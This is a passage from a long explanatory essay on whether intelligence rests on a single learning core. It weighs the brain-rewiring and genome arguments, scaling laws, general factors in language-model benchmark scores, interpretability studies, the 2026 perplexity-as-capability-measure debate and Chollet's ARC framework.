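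The evidence that the ferrets could see with this cortex is weaker. When the researchers presented lights in the part of the visual field that only the rewired pathway served, the animals responded as they would to a light, not a sound. They could also tell coarse stripes from finer ones, though not as well as animals using the normal pathway. An animal could pass the light test with little more than a detector for brightness, and the tests did not show that a ferret could use the rewired pathway to recognise an object or judge a distance. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen points out that the tests covered only very coarse aspects of vision and treats them as limited evidence for common principles. Sur told Reuters, in remarks that Bioprocess Online (2000) reprinted, that other areas could take over from a damaged visual cortex "in principle, but not in practice".

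Even perfect vision would have shown only that one sensory area can stand in for another. It would have provided little evidence about language or planning, and none about the parts of the brain outside the cortex, such as the cerebellum and the hippocampus, which have quite different circuits and matter a great deal for movement and memory.

### How much a genome can specify

Nielsen also approached the question by asking how much information it takes to describe a brain. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs out of three billion. Each base pair has four possible values, which takes two bits to record, so the difference comes to 250 million bits. Nobody knows how much of that concerns the brain, but Nielsen assumed half, or 125 million bits. English text carries about one bit per letter, so this is equivalent to about 25 million words, or thirty King James Bibles.

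That is far less information than it would take to describe the finished brain. Nielsen counted 100 trillion connections and allowed ten numbers to describe each, which gives about 70 quadrillion bits, roughly half a billion times as many. Genes therefore cannot list every connection. They have to supply rules for growing a brain, and the rest must come from the growth process, experience and chance.

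The estimate supports the idea that the instructions for an intelligent brain are far shorter than a description of the result, but it doesn't show that they amount to a single procedure. Twenty-five million words would leave room for 25,000 separate mechanisms with a thousand words of instructions each, far more than the hundreds of brain regions that Minsky cited as evidence against any single principle. The figure also covers only the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees. If most of the machinery of thought is common to both species, as Nielsen accepts it might be, the relevant part of the genome could be much larger. And DNA does nothing without a cell to read it, so part of the description lies in the cell, just as the length of AIXI's description depends on the computer chosen to run it.

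The figures also fit Nielsen's doubts about a thousand-line program. Such a program would contain perhaps 40,000 characters, about a three-thousandth of the 125 million letters he allowed for the brain. He ended by quoting the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who said in the 1980s that some of these developments might be "one hundred Nobel prizes away".

### How the idea reached deep learning

The uniform-cortex hypothesis reached computer scientists largely through Jeff Hawkins, who made a fortune from the PalmPilot pocket computer and then turned to brain theory. One of his readers was Andrew Ng, a Stanford machine learning researcher who later helped found Google's deep learning group. According to *Even when contrarians win, they lose*, a forum post about Hawkins's reputation, Ng said in an interview that the idea of one learning algorithm had pushed him, as a young researcher, towards work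 that might lead to general AI.

Ng explained the attraction in remarks that appear in The Dish's *Algorithm Intelligence* (2013). In the early days, he said, most people shared Minsky's view of the mind, so engineers would have to build separate modules for language, speech and so on, and then combine them. Hardly anyone could imagine finishing such a job. If a single algorithm could learn all these things, a small team had a chance.

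In 2012 Ng and colleagues at Google trained a large network on ten million unlabeled still images from YouTube, and one of its artificial neurons came to respond to cats' faces. The one-algorithm idea led people to expect this kind of result, although learning to recognize cats is a long way from general intelligence.

Deep learning researchers did not copy the cortex, however. In effect, they accepted Mountcastle's claim that one procedure is enough without accepting that it has to be the brain's. Hawkins wanted to work out the brain's procedure and build that. The Register (2014) quotes the opposing view that researchers should start with methods that work, make them more like the brain, and notice when this helps. Hawkins replied that Geoffrey Hinton and others who built on existing methods would never achieve real generality. The methods that worked relied on *backpropagation*, which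 calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error and adjusts it accordingly. Researchers still dispute whether the brain does anything similar.

Ng later became less definite about how many learning algorithms AGI would need. In his letter *Artificial General Intelligence: Hope or Hype?*, he expected that "some combination of learning algorithms, likely yet to be invented" would lead to AGI.

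### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", from March 2019, made the case for general learning without mentioning the cortex. Sutton had spent decades on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from a reward. He argued that AI research had followed the same pattern for 70 years. Researchers build their own understanding of a subject into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying. Then progress levels off, and eventually someone overtakes them with a simpler method that makes better use of growing computing power. Sutton gave chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision as examples. He argued that search and learning are the methods that keep improving with more computing power.

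The General Problem Solver also relied on search, and it made no progress on practical problems. Sutton would answer that computers were then far too slow, and that search needs to be combined with learning. He described the contents of minds as hopelessly complex, a point on which he agreed with Minsky. He concluded that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other minds, and build only the methods that can find and capture this complexity. So Sutton was looking for a compact learner, but he expected what it learned to be complex.

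Two Go programs from DeepMind fit the lesson well. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) describes how AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, first learned from 30 million moves in 160,000 human games and then improved by playing against itself. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, became stronger without human knowledge beyond the rules. After about 200 million games against itself over 40 days, it could beat people and every earlier program.

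DeepMind's next program, AlphaStar, fits less well. The video game StarCraft II has too many possibilities for AlphaStar to have learned from self-play alone, so it began with 65,000 human games. It beat strong players, but at first it could play only one of the game's three races, and only on maps it already knew, while even a weak human player has no trouble with a new map. AlphaGo Zero also needed a lot of experience. Sublime estimates that a person would take almost 45,000 years to play its training games.

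The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within days that human ingenuity had only moved elsewhere. For instance, people had used knowledge about vision to design networks in which an object looks the same wherever it appears in a picture. Bennett grants that scale will work eventually, but objects that this claim depends entirely on the word "eventually". A laboratory cannot use a lesson about the long run to decide whether its current method needs ten times more computing or a new idea.

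### Predicting the next word

Large language models are the biggest test so far of the one-algorithm idea. A program splits text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. Given a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its penalty, or *loss*, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If that token is "Paris" after "The capital of France is", the loss is 0.22 if the model gave it a probability of 80%, and 4.6 if it gave it 1%. Backpropagation then adjusts every number in the model slightly, so that the right token would have been more likely, and the process repeats over trillions of tokens.

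Predicting the next word well takes knowledge of the world, as Hutter had argued about compressing Wikipedia. A model needs everyday knowledge to predict "melted" after "Anna left the ice cream on the radiator and went out. When she came back, it had". Lenat's staff spent decades typing this kind of knowledge into Cyc.

By 2020 researchers had noticed that the average loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted a formula to the results:

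L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

L is the average loss per token on new text, N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens in the training data. The 1.69 is the loss due to the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. The middle term is the loss added by the model's limited size, and the last is the loss added by limited training data.

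The team tested the formula by building Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For these values the middle term is 0.083 and the last term is 0.163, so the predicted loss is about 1.94. That loss corresponds to an average uncertainty equal to a choice among seven equally likely tokens. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had four times as many parameters but was trained on only 300 billion tokens, giving a predicted loss of 1.99. Chinchilla took about as much computing to train as Gopher and did better on nearly every test, which persuaded other laboratories that they had been making their models too large and training them on too little text.

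Because the exponents are small, halving the middle term takes nearly eight times as many parameters, and halving the last takes twelve times as much text. Researchers who later refitted the formula got noticeably different constants, and laboratories have since added so many other kinds of training that nobody would use the formula to plan a leading model today.

Scaling laws are stronger evidence for a core than ordinary benchmark scores because researchers have used them to make predictions that came true. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had accurately forecast GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the computing power. That would hardly have been possible if every advance needed a new trick. But the forecast was only of average loss, which gives little idea of which abilities a larger model will have. Most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict, so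 a model could learn to follow a long argument while its average loss barely changed.

### Short programs and what they learn

The code for this kind of training can be short. Karpathy's 200-line program, microgpt, has 4,192 parameters and learns to invent plausible first names. His earlier nanoGPT consists mainly of two files of about 300 lines each, one to define the model and one to train it. With these files and eight powerful rented graphics chips, anyone can reproduce the smallest version of OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019, which has 124 million parameters, in about four days. With a few settings changed, the same model file can define the largest version, which has 1.5 billion.

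The two files take up about 30 kilobytes, while the 1.5 billion parameters take up about three gigabytes, or 100,000 times as much. Today's leading models are far larger, but the basic recipe has hardly grown. nanoGPT relies on a big software library, but microgpt works without one, so the library mainly provides speed. This closely resembles Nielsen's comparison between the genome and the wiring of the brain, since in both cases a fairly short set of instructions leads to something much too large to write by hand.

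Brains and language models are less alike in where the rest of their information comes from. A brain gets it from growth and one person's experience, while a language model gets it from the writing of millions of people. A child has heard perhaps 100 million words by the age of thirteen, and Chinchilla was trained on more than 10,000 times as many tokens. Much of the program's apparent generality might come from the breadth of its training text. Sutton himself later criticised language models for depending on what people have written.

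This leaves two different explanations of the same success. One is that researchers have already found the core, and it is simple learning at scale. Supporters of this view can point out that networks of nearly the same design also learn from images, sound and protein sequences, which would be surprising if the method were a trick for imitating prose.

The other account credits human data and a long list of engineering additions, none of which are in Karpathy's 600 lines. Laboratories filter and rebalance the training text. They train the model again on examples of good answers, then use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. They let the model write out its working before it answers, and surround it with software, called a harness, that gives it tools and memory.

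Karpathy's phrase "just efficiency" raises the question of whether leaving out a given addition would remove an ability or only make it less efficient to learn. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI compared the *transformer*, the design behind nearly all language models, with an older design. The older networks predicted tokens near the start of a passage just as well but did worse on later ones, because a transformer can use any earlier token directly. So at least one addition changed what models could learn at the sizes anyone tried, though it is general-purpose and not tied to any one subject. A core with a dozen such parts would be less elegant than Sutton's essay suggests, but still much smaller than Cyc.

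### 4,000 open problems

The two accounts lead to different expectations about tasks that nobody has done. If language models mostly reproduce what people have written, they should do poorly where there is nothing to reproduce. Bennett predicted this in 2025, writing that models which rely on scale "struggle with novelty and always will". Unsolved mathematics is a good test, because the training data cannot contain a solution that nobody has found.

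On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, reporting solutions or progress on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI counted 63% of the 372, about 234 problems, as fully solved, and special cases as solved in another 27%. For 42%, the release included a complete proof that a computer can check. Most of the results were general proofs, and only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find by trying many cases.

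Of the roughly 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model, it made progress on about 9% and fully solved about 6%. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI maths release* that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. Leech and colleagues put the cost of this very roughly at between $100 and $1,000.

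OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because a sign error invalidated one and two others that depended on it (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). Leech and colleagues counted 14 more that needed repairs, which they describe as normal at the frontier of mathematics. So few withdrawals make little difference to the argument about where the ability comes from.

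One of the solved problems asks whether an algorithm can take any equation such as y² = x³ − 2 and always correctly tell whether it has a solution in fractions. Mathematicians had known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for whole numbers. The obvious way to extend that result was to describe the whole numbers using equations about fractions, but nobody had managed it. The model proved that no algorithm exists for fractions either, and did so without providing such a description. Its 62-page proof draws on two other new results from the same release, and is hard to explain as a reproduction of the training data.

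The most celebrated result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The relevant zeros have real parts between 0 and 1, and nobody had been able to exclude them from any band of fixed width within that range. The model proved that none has a real part above 7/8 or, by symmetry, below 1/8. The mathematician Frank Calegari called this a strong intermediate result that "no one ever imagined would be proved" without the full Riemann hypothesis. The paper describes its contribution as making two existing methods compatible. Defenders of the human-data account can reasonably say that both methods came from people, though the same is true of most methods in any human mathematician's paper.

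This result is poor evidence of what one prompt can achieve, because it was one of two that OpenAI obtained outside its standard procedure. Leech and colleagues take this to mean that the result needed far more than three hours of computing. A month earlier, the same model had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that many agents worked on it for about 88 hours. The hardest problems still seem to need a large organised search as well as the model.

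A single prompt can also contain a lot of human help. OpenAI released only ten of the prompts from October. It had published the prompt for an earlier proof, and the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland told Scientific American that most of that prompt was meant to get the model to put in the effort. If the October prompts were similar, they encouraged the model rather than helping it with the mathematics. Sutherland also suspected that some famous problems are easier than they look, because their reputation keeps people from trying them. That might explain part of the 9%, but it hardly explains hundreds of results across most areas of mathematics.

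The October results are strong evidence against the claim that these models can only repeat what they have read, and against Bennett's "always". They also show that researchers don't have to adapt the system to each problem, as the builders of expert systems did. They are weaker evidence on whether simple learning at scale was enough, because OpenAI's announcement does not describe how the company trained the model. eWeek's *OpenAI's Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that OpenAI called an earlier system, which solved an 80-year-old geometry problem, a general-purpose model that had not been trained specifically for mathematics. But a general-purpose model could still have had extensive training in mathematics. The Decoder reported that OpenAI's model for the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad used reinforcement learning, and that critics wanted to know what data it was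 trained on.

Mathematics suits that kind of practice particularly well because a computer can often check an answer and reward the model without human help. In this respect it is more like Go than medicine or politics. To separate the effect of the learning procedure from that of the model's earlier training, researchers would have to train a comparable model without mathematics, give it the textbooks a student reads, and test how much it learned. The experiment would cost about as much as building a leading model, and a company that sells such models has little reason to fund it.

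## Whether test scores show one general ability in language models

Nobody has run that experiment, so researchers instead study the test scores of existing models. If one mechanism inside a language model helps with every subject, models in which it works better should score higher in all of them. Psychologists have reasoned about people this way for more than a century, and most of their arguments about what can be concluded from test scores also apply to models.

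### From test scores to a general factor

In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in others. Their French and English marks had a correlation of 0.67, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring that correlation shows that the marks in one subject could account for 45% of the variation in the other. Spearman also calculated a central score from all the marks, which had a correlation of 0.88 with the French marks, according to GreaterWrong's *General intelligence*. He called what this score measured *g*.

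Researchers often calculate such a score by *principal component analysis*. Suppose a group of people take three tests, and every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.6. Researchers first rescale the scores so that each test has a variance (a measure of spread) of 1, which makes the total variance 3. They then find the weighted sum of the three scores that varies most across people. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise choosing bigger weights would increase the spread.

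The three tests are interchangeable here, so the best weights are equal, at 1/√3 each. The unweighted sum of the scores has a variance of 6.6, of which 3 comes from the tests themselves and 6 × 0.6 from the correlations between them. Weighting the scores divides this by 3, so the *first component* has a variance of 2.2, or 73% of the total of 3.

The first component would account for a third of the variance even in three unrelated tests, so a large share is less impressive than it sounds. When all the correlations are equal, its share depends only on their size and on the number of tests. A large first component shows that the tests correlate, but it doesn't explain why.

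In people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance, as Krakauer (2026) notes in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Versions of *g* calculated from quite different sets of tests correlate above 0.95 with one another, and *g* predicts well how people do at school and at work. Psychologists therefore rarely dispute the statistic, but they disagree about whether a single thing in the brain produces it.

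### Correlation without a common cause

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that a general factor can arise without any general ability. If the mind contained 1,000 independent abilities and each test drew on 600 of them at random, any two tests would share about 360 abilities, and their correlation would be 360/600, or 0.6, as in the example above. The first component would again account for 73% of the variance, although none of the 1,000 abilities is more important than the rest.

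The *mutualism* model, which Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006, can explain correlated test scores even if the tests don't overlap. In this model, separate abilities help one another to grow. A child with a large vocabulary learns more from a mathematics textbook, and a child who can follow an argument learns more from reading. If three abilities have natural levels that are independent across people, and each ends up at its natural level plus a quarter of the other two's final levels, any two of them will have a correlation of 0.64.

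All three explanations predict positive correlations between tests, so these correlations cannot show which explanation is right. Thomson's model fits the view that intelligence is a large collection of separate parts, while a single cause would fit the idea of a kernel.

Eliezer Yudkowsky has long made a different objection, described on GreaterWrong. *g* describes differences among people, while anyone trying to build general intelligence needs to know what separates people from chimpanzees. An engineer designing the first aeroplane would learn little about how birds stay in the air from studying why some pigeons fly better than others. If every healthy human brain contains the same core of intelligence, that core will not show up in *g*. Likewise, comparing language models' scores cannot reveal what their shared learning procedure contributes.

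### Language models as test-takers

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, treated 39 models released between February 2019 and December 2025 as the test-takers and 14 benchmarks as the tests. More than half the possible scores were missing, because companies stop reporting a benchmark once their models have mastered it, and new benchmarks come out too late to be used on old models.

Krakauer compared, in pairs, the eight benchmarks that had enough models in common. All 28 correlations were positive, with an average of 0.82. Nineteen models had complete results on a core set of five tests, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, short programs and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variance in these scores, far more than it does in people's test scores.

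Part of that figure only reflects progress over time. Early models score low on every test and later ones score higher, so any two tests will correlate. Release dates accounted for between 47% and 72% of the variation in each score. To remove this effect, Krakauer compared each model's scores with those expected from its release date. The correlations all stayed positive, and the first component still accounted for 77% of the variance. When Krakauer shuffled the scores at random 10,000 times, a component this large almost never appeared.

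The "fall" in the paper's title refers to what happened when Krakauer analysed each period separately.

| Period | Models (four tests) | First component, four tests | First component, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 – February 2023 | 3 | 79% | – |
| March 2023 – March 2024 | 8 | 92% | 92% |
| April – September 2024 | 7 | 80% | 77% |
| September 2024 – 2025 | 4 | 64% | – |

Krakauer argues that until early 2024 every laboratory improved its models in the same way, by making them bigger and training them on more text, so all abilities rose together. After that, the laboratories began to specialise, building models that reason at length before answering, models tuned for programming and models that use tools.

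The 64% comes from only four models, so it means very little. In Krakauer's shuffling test, random scores for seven models on four tests gave a first component that explained 64% or more of the variance about one time in twenty. This would happen more often with four models. Krakauer accepts that the data cannot confirm a second factor.

The drop from 92% to 77% rests on seven models in each period. Krakauer argues that general progress cannot explain it, because models within a period came out only a few months apart. But the earlier period lasted 13 months, about twice as long as the later one, and scores in competition mathematics were rising by 34 points a year, so general progress would have inflated the earlier figure more. By 2024 the best models were also close to full marks on some tests. When scores bunch near the top, small chance differences decide the models' order and correlations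 weaken, even without any specialisation.

Krakauer also looked for trade-offs by removing the general factor and checking how the remaining scores were correlated. Seven of the ten correlations were now negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer concluded that models gain some abilities at the expense of others, but the arithmetic nearly guarantees this result. The remaining scores show how far a model is above or below its own overall level on each test. With five tests weighted almost equally, these differences must add up to about zero, which forces the average correlation to be around −1/4. It is more informative that the remaining scores for competition mathematics and graduate science tended to rise and fall together, as did those for school arithmetic and programming.

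Two other studies used larger samples. In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models and 12 tests, and found a general factor that explained about 66% of the variance, according to Krakauer. They thought it resembled crystallised intelligence, meaning acquired knowledge and skills. They found little sign of fluid intelligence, which people use on unfamiliar problems, so they preferred the term "achievement".

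Yangjun Ruan and two colleagues studied about 100 public models in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, also from 2024. The first principal component accounted for roughly 80% of the variance in standard benchmark scores, and the first three together accounted for about 97%. Within each family of models, scores on these components rose steadily with the computing used in training. These scores also predicted how well larger models would do on more complicated tasks, so the general factor is useful whatever causes it.

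The research organisation Epoch AI goes further and gives each model a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It relies on *item response theory*, a method that examiners use to compare pupils who have sat different papers. As hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this puts models and benchmarks on the same scale, even though few models have taken every test. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a steepness *a*. The expected score is:

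1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

If *a* is 1, a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and a model one unit more capable should score 73%. A computer adjusts all the values until the predictions match the known scores as closely as possible.

The index's formula assumes a single ability, so the index is not independent evidence for one. The assumption works well enough for tracking progress, but it misses some differences between models. In late 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch looked for a second dimension and found one he called "Claudiness". Anthropic's Claude models scored high on it because they were good at long tasks on a computer and comparatively weak at mathematics and interpreting images.

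### Data, size and the choice of tests

Language models have a general factor, at least on the tests that laboratories choose to report. This factor could arise in several ways without a core of general intelligence.

Model size is the most obvious alternative explanation for why scores on different tests rise together. If a series of models could only memorise, and each was trained on a library containing equal amounts of law and chemistry, a model with twice the capacity would store more of both. Law and chemistry scores would then rise together across the series, even though knowing one subject would not help with the other. Subtracting the effect of release dates, as Krakauer did, would not remove the effect of size, because laboratories release large and small models at the same time. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters had higher general scores, though the gains shrank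 as the models grew.

The general factor is in one respect easier to explain in models than in people, because much of it may come from a single known cause, the amount of training. But this doesn't explain how models work out their answers. More training would raise scores on all kinds of tests whether a model had one general ability or many separate ones.

Shared data has a similar effect. The laboratories all train on much the same internet text, and a laboratory that collects and cleans it well will improve its model in every subject at once. Many public models are also retrained versions of the same few originals, so a sample of 591 models contains far fewer than 591 independent cases. Because companies know which benchmarks their customers look at, they also try to raise their scores on all of them together.

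The result also depends on which tests are included. Most popular benchmarks consist of short written questions with definite answers, and answering these is a small part of what people do. In Krakauer's data, programming scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with scores on a harder test of general knowledge. When that test was added to the core five, the first component accounted for 62% of the variance instead of 90%, although only nine models had taken all six. Adding tests of drawing, remembering a conversation from last month or folding laundry might reduce that share further.

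A fairer test would compare models of the same size that had the same amount of training on different mixtures of text. If training on more code also improved legal reasoning, that would support either a common mechanism or mutualism. If it improved only programming, the general factor would look more like a by-product of larger models and more training.

### Strong on average, weak in places

A general factor does not make any particular model good at everything. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) starts from a definition of AGI by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues. They divided human abilities into ten domains, such as mathematics, working memory and speed, and averaged a model's scores across them. GPT-4 averaged 27% and GPT-5 averaged 58%, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories.

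Fourati objects that a plain average lets brilliance in one domain make up for total failure in another. A *generalised mean* is stricter:

M = ((s₁^p + … + sₙ^p) / n)^(1/p)

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores in the n domains, and p sets how much strengths can offset weaknesses. A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another gets 50, the ordinary average, when p = 1. Its overall score approaches 30, the geometric mean, as p approaches 0, and is 18, the harmonic mean, when p = −1. Fourati averages the results over all values of p from −1 to 1. This lowers GPT-4's score from 27% to 7% and GPT-5's from 58% to 24%.

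These exact figures deserve little weight. A single zero would reduce the stricter means to zero, so Fourati replaces zeros with a floor of one millionth of full marks. With a floor of 1% instead, GPT-5's geometric mean would be about 40% rather than 16%, even though its memory would be no better in practice. Two percentages on unrelated scales can easily be close by accident, so it is weak evidence that, as Fourati points out, GPT-5's score on ARC-AGI-2, a set of unfamiliar puzzles, is closer to 24% than to 58%.

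The unevenness was real, but factor analysis could not have detected it. If every model scores zero on a test of long-term memory, the scores don't vary, so they cannot correlate with scores on other tests. Test results could therefore show a very strong general factor even if all the models had the same gaps.

Whether such gaps count against a core depends on what the core is supposed to do. A core that only handles reasoning could exist in a system that stores no memories, since someone with severe amnesia can still reason well. But if the core is supposed to produce every ability, a score that stays at zero shows that something is missing, either from the core or from how the builders use it.

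### What the parts inside a model do

The surest way to tell whether models use one mechanism or many is to look inside them. The arithmetic studies described earlier found many crude rules of thumb, which the models used for sums in several formats. Other studies have found mechanisms that models use for a wider range of tasks.

Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic published some of the most detailed examples in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025). They built a more readable substitute for parts of Claude 3.5 Haiku and traced how the substitute's *features*, patterns of activity that represent something recognisable, affected one another. Then they altered the same patterns in the original model to see if its answers changed as expected.

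"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that a language model adds 36 and 59 using two processes side by side. One estimates the rough size of the answer, and the other works out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 must end in 5. The model also used the second process to predict the year in a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal began in 1960, so volume 36 dates from 1995 (1959 + 36).

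The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Some of the model's features were specific to one language, but it used the same features for "small" and "opposite" in all three. When the researchers replaced "small" with "hot" inside the model, it answered "cold" in the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as large in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. If this trend continues, larger models will rely less on separate methods for separate tasks. But the researchers got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and these may have been the ones that were easier to explain.

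Some shared parts help a model identify its task. Given "hot: cold, tall: short, wet:", a model has to infer that the user wants opposites. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025), Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt studied this ability in 12 models by disabling some of their *attention heads*, the components that carry information from one token to another. The most important heads, especially in the larger models, were a small group that condense the examples into a code for the task. These heads handle many tasks, so they are closer to general machinery than a neuron that responds to answers between 150 and 180. But they only identify the task, and other parts of the model have to carry it out.

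Brain scans show that one network of regions becomes active when people do difficult tasks of almost any kind, and some neuroscientists consider it the physical basis of *g*. In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), Badr AlKhamissi and colleagues used neuroscientists' methods for finding such networks to look for counterparts in language models. In 18 models they found units that specialised in language, and disabling these damaged the models' language far more than disabling the same number of randomly chosen units. Only some of the models seemed to have a general reasoning network, although a core of intelligence ought to be present in every capable model.

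So far, the components found inside models fit Thomson's account better than Spearman's. Even the arithmetic results fit it, since many of the important neurons helped with more than one operation. Models may contain a very large number of components, some narrow and some widely useful, with each task using a different selection. That would be enough to produce a strong general factor. But researchers have mostly studied small tasks in models that are now old, because those are the cases their tools can handle. They could easily have missed a general mechanism that only matters in long tasks, such as a three-hour proof.

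### One number for intelligence

In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed that laboratories compare their models by a single number, *perplexity*, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. Its logarithm is the average loss used in the scaling laws. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, justified the choice with what amounts to a claim about the core of intelligence. He wrote that techniques for particular abilities are mostly ways of "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data, even though modern AI may look like a collection of such techniques.

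Pachocki published OpenAI's figures in support. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), the logarithm of perplexity was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1, meaning that the average uncertainty went from that of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to that of choosing among 2.1.

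A week later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate. They suggested perplexity as the shared measure, calling it their "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

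Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after its first stage of training. But perplexity does not reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning.

Kaplan compared loss with scores on a capability index similar to Epoch's. GPT-4o and OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 and o3 scored 149, as Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but scored only 137, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). A limit based on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan added that a laboratory could make its loss look worse without weakening its model, and that such a limit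 would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers riskier.

OpenAI's published perplexity figures support Kaplan's main point. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that they show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on Epoch's index began rising almost twice as fast in April 2024, and links the change to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Someone tracking only perplexity would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in those years.

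All this is consistent with Pachocki's view that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model has already gained from prediction. On that view, GPT-4.5 might have beaten o3 if it had received the same reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning instead adds something of its own, there are at least two learning procedures to explain. Testing this would take a set of models with different prediction losses and identical reinforcement learning, which the figures from OpenAI and Anthropic do not include.

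Pachocki also forecast that further transformative abilities will appear when the logarithm of perplexity reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He did not specify which abilities, so almost any impressive result could count as confirming the forecast. Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes, likewise objected to the figures so far because nobody had predicted which capabilities would arrive at which level of loss.

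## ARC: testing the ability to learn new tasks

Perplexity and most benchmarks measure what a model can already do. A different approach is to give a system tasks it has never seen and measure how well it learns them. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, made the best-known case for this in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, and published a set of visual puzzles, called ARC, to test it.

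### Skill and the ability to acquire it

Chollet argued that skill at any one task is no evidence of intelligence in a machine, because developers can produce as much skill as they like with built-in knowledge or training data. A chess program, for example, may play well because programmers wrote rules for it or because it played millions of practice games. Everyone who plays chess well had to learn it, however, so a strong human player is probably good at learning other things too.

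Chollet rejected both Minsky's view that the mind is a collection of special-purpose programs and the opposite view that it starts as a blank slate. In his view, people learn most of what they know, but they start life with assumptions about the world and about how to learn. He regarded the assumptions about how to learn as intelligence itself, and called understanding them "effectively our end goal". He was therefore searching for a kernel in the sense of a learning procedure.

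Chollet didn't expect the procedure to be universal. People can quickly find a route through a small set of points that is close to the shortest, but when asked for the longest route they do worse than a very simple rule of thumb. He therefore opposed the Legg-Hutter measure, which covers every world a computer could simulate, and wanted to compare machines with people on the kinds of tasks people can learn.

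In simplified form, each task contributes this much to a system's intelligence:

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The full formula averages this over many tasks, giving more weight to the ones we value. Chollet measured each quantity except skill as a fraction of the shortest program that does the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the part of that program present in the system at the start. Experience is the new, relevant information the system receives in training. Generalisation difficulty is the part still missing after combining the starting system with the shortest program that handles all the training examples perfectly.

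Suppose three systems end up playing a new game equally well, with a skill of 1.

| System | Generalisation difficulty | Prior knowledge | Experience | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Slow learner | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Program written for this game | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The slow learner needs to go through the same lessons three times, so it uses three times as much experience. The program written for the game plays just as well, but it scores zero because it had nothing to learn.

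Chollet's idea of generalisation also led him to question AIXI's preference for simple explanations. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 belongs to group A and 0.15 to group B. The shortest rule is that only positive numbers belong to B. If −0.1 also belongs to B, that rule fails, but a longer program that stores both numbers and assigns the label of the nearer one classifies it correctly. Chollet concluded that preparing for an uncertain future takes more information than summarising the past. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Solomonoff's method would also keep the longer program, with a lower weight.

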